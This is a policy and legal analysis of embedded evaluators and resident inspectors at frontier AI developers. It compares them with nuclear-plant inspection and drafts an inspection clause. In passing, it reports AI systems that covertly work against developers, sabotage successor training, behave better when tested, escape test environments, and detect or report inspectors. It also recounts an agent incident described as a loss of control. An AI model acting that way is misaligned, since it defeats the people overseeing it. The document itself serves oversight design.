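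Neither pledge gave an evaluator a right to enter. A public promise of this kind is not a contract, and the company can reinterpret it. The Federal Trade Commission can treat some broken promises as deceptive business practices, but it would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. That would be hard to show for a promise about evaluators' access.

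On September 29, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump encouraged them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The accord is voluntary and carries no penalty for refusing an evaluator. The quoted wording does not mention employee-like access, so a developer could arguably satisfy it by hiring an accounting firm to review its written policies. CNBC reported that nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to.

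The companies and evaluators were still arguing about publication in early October. Reuters' sources said that as late as October 5, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Under such a contract, what an evaluator can publish depends largely on what the company may call confidential.

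Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, through its specialist AI business, Faculty. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is so large that its survival hardly depends on Anthropic, but it still has a reason not to offend a business partner.

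### METR at Anthropic

The closest arrangement to the NRC's began on October 15, when Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* compares it to the access of the company's own risk assessment teams. That is more precise than the comparison in Section 50.70, which does not specify which plant employees it means.

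Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. They must withhold customer data, material protected by attorney-client privilege and details of how the company's models are designed (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). The last exception resembles one that United Nuclear requested for proprietary information in 1978, which the NRC refused. Withholding design details is probably tolerable for judging how a model behaves, but it could matter if a design choice made the model harder to monitor.

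METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. This is a sensible compromise, because a company that redacts an embarrassing fact risks a public complaint from the reviewers who saw it.

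METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers, and so the only one on these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less access but can publish without prior permission. In the lowest tier, organizations such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. Inexperienced evaluators do make mistakes, but a company that decides when an evaluator no longer needs approval can also keep requiring it of a critical one.

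### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. The four agreements differ a good deal. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also describes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and imposing cooling-off periods.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Only agreed models, periods and questions |
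| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One selected run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests of its trained models are good enough | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring training runs by analyzing what happens inside the model | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

METR's assessment covers reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. METR decides what to look for within the selected run.

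Apollo has the largest announced team, with six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the team's access as "scoped". OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. But according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), it agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavorable. The promise also covers redactions, and Apollo may explain publicly how the limits affected its conclusions.

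Apollo's evaluators can speak only to employees OpenAI has chosen, and they must send follow-up questions about confidential matters through the company. They cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The NRC's rules, by contrast, let inspectors consult workers privately. An ironworker like William Smart could not have reported defects at Callaway through an interview his employer had arranged. OpenAI's confirmation procedure protects readers from rumor, but it works worst when an employee says something the company would rather not confirm.

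In the autumn OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and the public evidence does not show who is right. The NRC could insist on investigating Smart's dismissal at Callaway because the builder held a permit, but an embedded evaluator can only ask to investigate. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If that fear is widespread, evaluators will learn less from the staff they are allowed to meet, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

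Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work from early December with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only. Transluce's staff can read chains of thought, some of OpenAI's private tests and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI provides the computing power and a temporary workspace, and Transluce accepts no payment. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

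The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging of these restrictions. Such models are often more capable than released ones, and the public has no other way to learn about them. The committee will see the results, but it is part of the organization being assessed.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge, though he praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators and notes that it admitted them voluntarily. He thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. That is hard to dispute, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. OpenAI says the pilots support its commitments under the White House accord (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). That may well be true, since those commitments are weaker than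 Altman's pledge.

The limits soon became an issue. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), published on December 4, reported that Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect such behavior. The right to describe limits helps here because readers will not mistake an inconclusive result for a clean one. But it does not give Apollo the missing evidence, and OpenAI faces no penalty for withholding it beyond some bad publicity.

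### What the law can compel

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act. The office may also investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work.

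Access to the model is through an application programming interface (API) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A request must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. Under Article 101, a company that deliberately or negligently fails to give access faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to fine providers of these models took effect in August 2026.

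At 3 percent, a developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million, while a reactor owner risks a little over $300,000 a day. The EU power is also much better defined than a voluntary pilot, because the company cannot choose the evaluators or approve their conclusions. But Article 92 covers models and does not mention offices, staff interviews or continuing presence, and the Commission needs a reason for each evaluation. A resident inspector can enter a pump room because something sounded odd, whereas an EU evaluator has to know enough to justify a request. The EU power is better suited to examining what a finished model can do than how the company trained it.

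Illinois has taken up audits in SB 315. Under an audit requirement, unlike a right of inspection, the company normally hires the auditor and has to show him enough to support an opinion, so the state receives his conclusion but not the evidence behind it. Audits can check whether a developer follows its own written safety plan, but they are less likely to uncover a problem the plan did not anticipate. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, notes that a few states, recently including California, have adopted a related model in which private bodies called independent verification organizations check developers.

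Congress has not given federal officials a comparable power. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, complained after the Hugging Face incident that even reporting such events was voluntary. Leicht, writing before the November elections, doubted that Congress would act soon.

Governments can also get evidence by investigating a company or suing it. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already opened an inquiry into the AI industry. The state and the FTC can both compel a company to hand over documents and testimony, as the NRC can with a subpoena. But this happens after the damage, and lawyers for both sides fight over each request, so it is a poor way to discover a problem with a training run while it is under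 way.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) mainly argues that testing a finished model comes too late. It says such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Companies use their best models internally long before releasing them, and a model that works against its developer could do harm there, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

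This case is persuasive on timing, because an evaluator who sees only the final model cannot observe how staff responded to a warning three months earlier. However, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

Leicht proposes something more permanent than the pilots. A few people from an outside organization would always be inside each developer, reading its internal messages and logs, eating in the cafeteria and asking to talk to executives. He thinks they should oversee the company rather than a particular model, because the dangerous decisions may be about how to set up a training run, long before there is a product to test. The evaluators would also investigate incidents and could alert the government if they saw an imminent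 danger.

He would give this job to private evaluators because they have the expertise and already know the developers' staff. They could also work for whichever department eventually wins control of AI policy. He thinks government officials inside private companies would be too intrusive, and he compares the idea to the Chinese Communist Party's presence in Chinese firms. This argument seems overstated, because the NRC has kept federal employees inside private power stations since 1978, and their role there is not much like the Party's. His point about expertise is stronger, because the government would need years to recruit people who could do METR's work.

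Until Congress acts, Leicht would rely on pressure from the White House. An official would call the head of a company and ask for the evaluators to be let in. Leicht expects developers to agree because they don't want a fight with the administration before going public. He admits this is an objectionable way to govern. It would probably work for a time, but it depends on who makes the calls, and the same official could call to have a troublesome evaluator removed.

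An on-site office may matter less for AI than for reactors. A reactor inspector has to be there to see a valve or hear a pump, while most of the evidence at an AI developer consists of code, logs and transcripts that someone with the right account could read elsewhere. Bank supervision is a closer comparison, and Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Some regulators, such as the U.S. Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, keep staff permanently in banks' offices, but British regulators generally do not. Under either approach, a dedicated team follows one institution all year and can demand information when it wants to.

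An office is still useful. A company is more willing to show an unreleased model on its own secured computers than to send it elsewhere, and people mention things over lunch that they would not put in writing. But an evaluator would get much more from an account alone than from a desk without one, or from a desk that came with a list of approved people to talk to.

### Trade secrets, scarce staff and capture

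Developers worry that embedded evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. According to Reuters, the ideas under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The concern is legitimate because training methods are easier to take away than reactor parts. However, having employees watch evaluators would do the same harm as the escorts that the NRC ruled out in 1979. A ban on working for two developers at once, with a cooling-off period, addresses the risk of leaks without affecting what the evaluator sees.

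Redactions are a harder problem because what a company considers its most valuable secret, such as how it trained a model, can be what a reader needs to judge the risk. METR's terms at Anthropic address this by letting METR see most of the evidence and criticize any redactions. The public then has to trust METR, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic alone.

There are also very few evaluators. Leicht says METR is the closest to a complete embedded evaluator, Apollo is getting close, and the others have narrower abilities. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ban on working at two developers would have to apply to individuals. If it covered whole organizations, one of the two companies would lose its most experienced evaluator.

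Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that the six people at Anthropic are enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says a team that size would spend most of its capacity just keeping up with internal documents, and that the comparison with banks counts against Anthropic because large banks get whole teams of examiners. He is right about the numbers, but the NRC's first resident inspectors worked alone at sites with hundreds of workers and still roughly doubled the time spent on inspection. Six people can learn a good deal if they choose what to look at, but they cannot certify that the rest is safe. Leicht plausibly expects official recognition to help evaluators recruit, but they would compete for the same researchers as the companies they assess.

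The evaluators may also come to see things as the developers do. They know the staff, share their interests and may hope to work there. Money adds to the risk. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before agreeing to be assessed by it, though Goodfire reportedly turned the company down. Leicht replies that the danger is greatest while developers can choose their evaluators, and that evaluators could be more critical once the government required companies to admit them. Such a requirement should reduce the fear of losing access, but it would do little about friendliness or a shared good opinion of the company, which misled the NRC at Davis-Besse even though federal law guaranteed its inspectors' access.

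Leicht suggests rotating evaluators and increasing their number, and he accepts that the government would also have to oversee them. To do that, it would need officials who could tell a good assessment from a bad one. He prefers private evaluators partly because the government lacks such people, so his plan only postpones the need to hire them.

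## An inspection clause for AI developers

Much of Section 50.70 would work for AI developers with small changes. Its reliance on a license would not, because nobody needs a license to train a model. It also ties inspectors' access to that of regular employees, which would not work because few employees at an AI developer have access to its most dangerous property. The passages marked "Draft" below were written for this reference and do not come from any bill. In them, "the Agency" means whatever federal body Congress might choose.

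### A duty without a license

The reactor rule applies to "each applicant for or holder of a license". According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, President Trump ordered agencies in June 2026 to develop a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, and the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. A licensing requirement for AI developers would have to come from Congress.

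Congress could also authorize inspections without licensing AI developers. The federal mine safety law binds mine operators directly and gives inspectors the right to enter. Licensing would let the government suspend a company's license if it refused inspection. It would also let the government argue that the company had agreed to inspection, although courts give that argument limited weight.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act comes closest to the reactor model. Congress would have to approve each AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would charter the smaller ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Charters would need renewal every ten years. An inspection clause would fit easily into a charter. But the proposal, which is not yet a bill, does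 not define "AI company", and a vote in Congress on each large developer would probably depend on the developer's politics as much as its safety.

The government could use its purchasing power instead. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, S. 5601, would require AI suppliers with Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million to report how they vet staff, control access and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026)). A contract is a sound legal basis for inspection, but a company can avoid the duty by not selling to the Pentagon.

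*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could choose to submit to oversight by private bodies that the government authorizes, in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Inspection could be one of the terms. A developer's consent would be more genuine than a reactor owner's, but the developer could also leave when the inspectors found a problem.

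The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, offers a better basis for an inspection duty. It would in effect require registration, because a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. The department would have no power to refuse a statement, so the requirement would not delay anyone's work, but Congress could attach an inspection duty to it. The bill's penalty for failing to file is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a company that spends billions could ignore. The draft therefore uses registration but also binds developers directly, as the mine law does.

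The bill may change substantially. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but the president is a Republican, so the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

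### Which developers

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain why such a threshold becomes less useful over time. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly used too little computing to meet the threshold. It is also unclear which computing to count, such as whether to include a run that failed and had to restart. They would instead regulate companies whose spending on AI exceeds a set amount. This approach suits inspection because a resident inspector watches a company's work as a whole.

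The FRONTIER Act also has a size test. A large developer must have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A start-up that had raised billions but sold nothing would escape. Anthropic's own draft bill would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The "or" catches the start-up. A test of spending alone does the same and is simpler:

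> Draft: A covered developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models and, with its affiliates, has spent over $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must register with the Agency. This section binds it whether or not it registers.

A company that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model would fall outside this definition. But resident inspection is practical for only a few companies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier.

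### What inspectors check

Section 50.70 allows any inspection necessary for the purposes of the Atomic Energy Act. A reactor inspector can also use the plant's license and detailed technical rules to tell whether a pump test met the standard. AI has few such agreed standards. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for each developer's safety plan, and private organizations that it licenses would judge whether the largest developers' precautions were adequate. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

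An inspector can find out whether the monitoring system the company described is switched on, whether a model reached the internet when it should not have, and whether anyone responded to an alarm. Her findings can't settle whether the benefits outweigh the risks, but others can use them as better evidence when they weigh the two.

Like auditors, inspectors who only checked a developer against its own safety plan would miss risks the plan left out. One resident inspector at Davis-Besse thought the clogged filters were outside his inspection program. Under the draft, inspectors would therefore assess risk whether or not the developer has broken a rule.

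The clause also needs an outer limit, because an administration could use inspectors to press a company over what its chatbot tells people about politics. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Under that definition, inspectors would have no grounds to inspect a model's opinions. The draft also leaves out antitrust, which Section 50.70 includes.

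### Training runs, messages and logs

The reactor rule allows inspection of "records, premises, activities" and licensed materials. An AI developer's activities are its training runs and its staff's use of its models, and most of the evidence is in its records.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to appear while a model is still in training. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would give the National Security Agency access to a model and information about its training before the model is released. By then training has finished, and the company's staff may have used the model for months. The draft covers training runs in progress and internal use. Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.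 An inspector could follow that work only by seeing what AI agents had done inside the company.

Staff messages are the most contentious item. At Davis-Besse the best evidence was on an internal form, but an AI engineer who notices that a monitor has stopped working is likely to mention it in a chat channel. The same channels contain gossip, news of illnesses and complaints about managers. The draft clause therefore covers only work messages that the inspector needs for one of its purposes. It exempts legally privileged material, which Anthropic also withholds from METR. Because customers have not agreed to inspection, their conversations would need a further rule from the Agency, probably requiring the developer to remove names first.

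The right to read logs is of little use if the company deletes them after a month. The agents' activity around the Hugging Face attack, for example, lasted two months. Keeping every transcript for a year would take a great deal of storage, but the expense would be modest for a company that spends $1 billion on AI.

The draft clause requires an AI developer to let the Agency's authorized representatives inspect the developer's records, work messages, premises, models, training runs and internal use of models, as necessary to assess risks of catastrophic harm or investigate safety incidents. Privileged material is exempt. The developer must keep logs for one year.

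### Contractors and rented data centers

Section 50.70(a) does not mention contractors, so in its Callaway order the NRC had to define "licensee" to include them. An AI clause should settle in advance whether it covers contractors, because developers often train models in data centers that other companies own.

The owner of a data center controls the building, the power and the machines, while the developer controls the run and the data. An inspector can read a log with only the developer's cooperation, but needs the owner to let them into the building to check whether a machine has no outside connection.

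> Draft: It must secure the same access wherever a contractor trains, runs or stores its models.

This puts the duty on the developer, which would write access for inspectors into its lease, so the data center's owner would have agreed to admit them. A developer that could not get that term would have to rent elsewhere. If all the large data center companies refused, Congress would need to bind them too. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders similarly bind anyone who knows of the order and acts together with the developer, but the act does not extend auditors' access to data centers in that way.

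Data centers abroad are harder to inspect, since an American inspector cannot enter one without the host country's consent. Developers can also move their computing easily. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through overseas data centers, as Lau and colleagues report. The inspector's login would work wherever the machines were. Under a strict reading, the draft would bar a developer from training in a country that refused entry to inspectors, but Congress might prefer to accept remote access there.

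### Hours and notice

A training run can continue day and night for weeks, often with only an engineer on call. An inspector's account should work at any hour, since opening a log at three in the morning is no burden on the developer. The draft does not require inspectors to give notice, because someone can change a setting or stop a process in seconds, much faster than a crew can fix a valve.

A developer should not have to make its head of research available at night to answer a routine question, and the reactor rule does not require a licensee to have anyone available either. But the developer cannot make the inspector wait for an employee before she looks at a system herself.

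### Why parity with employees fails

Hundreds of people work close to a reactor's dangerous equipment, but none of them can take the reactor off the site, so "regular plant employees" is a usable, though vague, standard for inspectors' access. At an AI developer, the most dangerous object is the file containing the model's weights. Anyone who copies it can run the model elsewhere without its safeguards, and the company cannot get the copy back.

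Developers have good reason to give very few people access to the model weights. If inspectors had only a typical employee's access, they could read the company's internal documents but might not see the weights or the logs of a sensitive run. If they had the same access as the most trusted engineers, each inspector would be one more person for a foreign intelligence service to bribe or hack.

Inspectors' access is better compared with that of the staff whose job is to assess, monitor or stop models. METR's terms at Anthropic already use a similar comparison. Its weakness is that the developer controls whether these staff exist and what they know. A reactor cannot run without operators who have wide access, but a company can train a model without a risk team, or with one that it tells very little. The draft gives inspectors the broadest access that any of these risk staff have, and if there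 are none, the general right to inspect records still applies.

Even with this comparison, the weights need stricter treatment:

| What the inspector wants | Access | Nearest thing at a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, work messages, test results | Her own account, at any hour | Condition reports and test records |
| Logs and monitoring of runs and internal use, including chains of thought | Her own account, read-only, at any hour | Control-room instruments and logbooks |
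| Any model, released or internal | Her own tests, on the developer's computers | Watching a pump test |
| Weights | The developer's secured machine, within a day, with an employee present and no copying | An area under a two-man rule |

An employee's presence in the last case is not the kind of escort that the NRC ruled out in 1979. A careful developer would not let its own engineers handle the weights alone either, just as reactor staff must enter some areas in pairs. Inspectors would rarely need to read the weights anyway, because they would usually be checking who had copied them or comparing a digital fingerprint of the file with that of the model in use. The comparison would confirm that the developer had not given the inspectors a tamer version to test.

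Under the draft clause, inspectors have immediate, unescorted access at any hour, as broad as any employee has for assessing, monitoring or stopping models. They may test any model. They may examine weights within a day of asking, but only on the developer's machines and with an employee present, and they may not copy them.

### The office and the terminal

The office space requirement would apply to AI developers almost unchanged, because an inspector needs a room where employees can talk to her without a manager listening. The guideline of 250 square feet is unnecessary, and the newest reactor rules drop it.

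The digital counterpart is harder to design. Under Section 50.70 the NRC supplies its inspectors' telephones and furniture, so the licensee has no control over them. An inspector at an AI developer has to work in the developer's systems, where administrators can normally see who opened which file. If she searches for an engineer's name, the company may know by the next day who has been talking to her.

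One solution is to copy the logs and messages continuously to a computer in the inspector's office that the Agency controls. The developer would see that everything had been copied but not what the inspector searched for. Nobody at the company could alter the copy, which also protects the evidence. But the copy would be a target for thieves, so it should exclude model weights and stay on the premises.

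The developer also has a legitimate reason to watch its systems, since an inspector could steal from it. The Agency could keep a record of the inspector's searches and show it to the developer's security staff if there were evidence of theft. The developer would have to trust the Agency to check the record, which is uncomfortable but would leave it no worse off than a reactor owner.

The Agency can keep its tests of models only partly private. The tests have to run on the developer's chips, so the developer will know when they run and how much computing power they use. The Agency can keep the questions and answers out of the developer's ordinary logs, but a determined administrator might still recover them.

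> Draft: The developer must provide a private office at fair rent, and accounts and copies of logs that inspectors can search unobserved.

### Security and trade secrets

A reactor inspector must follow the site's rules on security, radiation and personal safety. Of these rules, those on security matter most for AI developers. Inspectors should use the same locked-down computers and pass the same entry checks as employees. The government should do the background checks, as the NRC insisted in 1979, so that the company does not acquire a file on each inspector.

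The FRONTIER Act lets a developer impose security rules on the auditor it hires, including limits on taking notes, copying and removing material. Limits on copying and removal are reasonable, but a limit on notes is not, because an inspector who cannot write down a figure cannot compare it with next week's. The bill is stricter with developers in its section on the organizations that would assess the very largest companies, where security rules must be "narrowly tailored" and the assessor must report any material limit on its access.

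The draft has no exception for training methods, although Anthropic withholds details of model design from METR. If a training reward taught a group of agents to break out of their test environment, such an exception would hide the cause of the incident from inspectors.

Published inspection reports could reveal a developer's secrets, so the Agency should decide what to remove after hearing from the developer. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department review a disputed redaction within 30 days, and it exempts assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests. Leaks by former staff are harder to control. The criminal law against leaking trade secrets covers federal employees but does not clearly cover contractors, so Congress would have to extend it if private evaluators did the inspecting. Barring former staff from joining a rival developer for one year would help, although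 it would deter some of the few people who can do the work.

> Draft: Inspectors must follow employees' security rules and keep trade secrets confidential. They may take notes.

### Warnings by staff and AI agents

Section 50.70(b)(4) requires a reactor owner to ensure that its workers do not announce an inspector's presence to "other persons at the facility". An inspector at an AI developer can work by logging in to its systems, so a similar ban there has to cover her searches as well as her presence. Security staff who manage accounts will know that she has one, but they break the rule only if they tell others when she uses it.

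AI agents now do much of the work that employees of these companies used to do, and an agent is not a "person". An agent could notice an inspector's activity in a log and tell an engineer. It could also change its own behavior, as models under test sometimes do. A ban that covered only people would not prevent either, and a company could get around it by setting an agent to watch for inspectors.

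A developer cannot guarantee what an AI agent will do. In 1988 the utilities' lawyer complained that no training program could ensure silence from every contractor's employee, and that objection is stronger for a system its makers do not fully understand. The draft therefore keeps "ensure" for workers, but for AI systems it forbids the developer to design them to detect or report inspectors. If an agent did so unprompted, the company would not have violated this paragraph, but the inspector would have a safety incident to investigate.

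> Draft: The developer must ensure that its workers do not disclose an inspector's presence or searches, and must not design AI systems to detect or report them.

### Who would inspect, and at what cost

The obvious federal body to carry out inspections is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a small division of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The wording of an inspection clause will not matter much if that office can call off an inspection.

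Section 50.70 refers to the Commission's "duly authorized representatives", who need not be its employees. The draft keeps the phrase, so the Agency could send people from METR or Apollo Research on its own authority, without letting the developer choose among them. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. The clearance problem can be solved, but capacity is a serious problem for the government too.

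If each developer had as many inspectors as the Federal Reserve has for each of the largest banks, 15 to 20, then five to ten developers would need roughly 75 to 200. At an assumed $400,000 per inspector for pay, equipment and support, the program would cost between $30 million and $80 million a year, or up to $8 million for each developer. That is about 2.4 percent of annual AI spending for a company that spent $1 billion over three years, and about a quarter of one percent for one that spent $10 billion. In a separate section, Congress could recover the money through fees, as it does from reactor owners.

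### Workers who talk to inspectors

The clause itself should provide for private interviews. Section 50.70 omits them because other NRC rules cover them, but no such rules would accompany an AI statute. Apollo's evaluators at OpenAI can speak only to employees the company has chosen, a restriction the clause has to prevent.

The FRONTIER Act would let anyone report a safety incident to the Commerce Department in confidence, but it does not forbid companies to fire people for reporting. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, pending since May 2025, would forbid such firings. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in September.

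Federal law already protects a person who confidentially gives the government a trade secret to report a suspected violation of law. This protection helps less in AI than in most industries, because much of what worries AI researchers is legal. The Whistleblower Protection Act would also cover a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety.

> Draft: Inspectors may speak privately with any worker. The developer must not retaliate.

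This paragraph would let the Agency investigate a dismissal like the ones at OpenAI, as the NRC did at Callaway. The Agency would not have to side with the worker, since a company can have good reasons to fire someone who has also spoken to an inspector.

### What follows a refusal

The NRC could threaten to suspend a permit, while the FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million a day if a developer denies an assessor access. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, or about $55 million a day, the maximum fine would be under 2 percent of daily revenue.

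The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce stop work on a model, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobedience, but only if the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft bill is narrower, since the government would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. Both powers are defensible as controls on models, but they fail as sanctions for refusing inspection, because the government would have to prove the danger before it had seen the evidence.

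Refusing an inspection should therefore be a separate ground for a sanction. As at Callaway, the sanction should last only until the company complies and stop only the activity that the inspector could not see. The Callaway dispute took almost eleven months, longer than many training runs would last, so the draft gives the court three days. Congress would also have to reconcile this sanction with the FRONTIER Act, which makes its emergency orders the only way for the government to limit a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A pause for refusing inspection rests on a different ground, but a developer would surely argue otherwise.

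Under the draft clause, a developer that refuses an inspection must preserve what the inspector requested. It has 24 hours to ask a federal court for a ruling, and the court must rule within three days. If the developer does not ask, or loses, the Agency may halt the activity concerned until the inspection occurs and fine the developer up to $1 million a day.

### Would it need a warrant?

An AI developer would have a stronger argument than a reactor owner that inspectors need a warrant, because the exception to the warrant requirement covers closely regulated businesses and AI has very little regulation. In *Donovan v. Dewey*, the Supreme Court did not require a long history of regulation, but it still looked for regulation that was pervasive and regular. If Congress passed the inspection clause alone, the government would have to cite the inspections themselves as the close regulation that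 makes a warrant unnecessary. Its case would be much stronger if Congress also required registration, minimum safety measures and incident reports.

*New York v. Burger* sets three conditions for warrantless inspections. The first, a substantial government interest, would be easy to show, because the heads of the companies have called for slower development and OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company. The second, a need to inspect without a warrant, is less clear. Developers would have to preserve their logs, but a run in progress changes by the hour. The third is that the program must be an adequate substitute for a warrant. It would be regular and limited to a few known companies, but its inspectors would have wide discretion over what to read.

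The draft should survive even if a court refused to apply the exception. Los Angeles lost *Patel* because hotels had no chance of a neutral review before they faced punishment, and the 24-hour paragraph gives developers that chance. If a court insisted on warrants, the Agency could get them under *Marshall v. Barlow's* by showing that it inspects every covered developer. With five to ten developers, it would need five to ten warrants a year.

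Access to staff messages is the part of the clause most likely to fail in court. A judge might uphold access to training logs but require a specific reason before an inspector could search a named employee's messages. That would be tolerable, since the inspector could usually give such a reason.

Using private inspectors would not avoid the Fourth Amendment problem. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules.

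### Would it be a taking?

The draft includes registration partly because Chief Justice Roberts named it in *Cedar Point*, alongside permits and licenses, as something the government may grant on condition of inspection. But registration has to be a benefit. A reactor license is one, because nobody had a right to own a reactor. Companies already train AI models freely, so a developer could object that registration only lets it do what it could do before.

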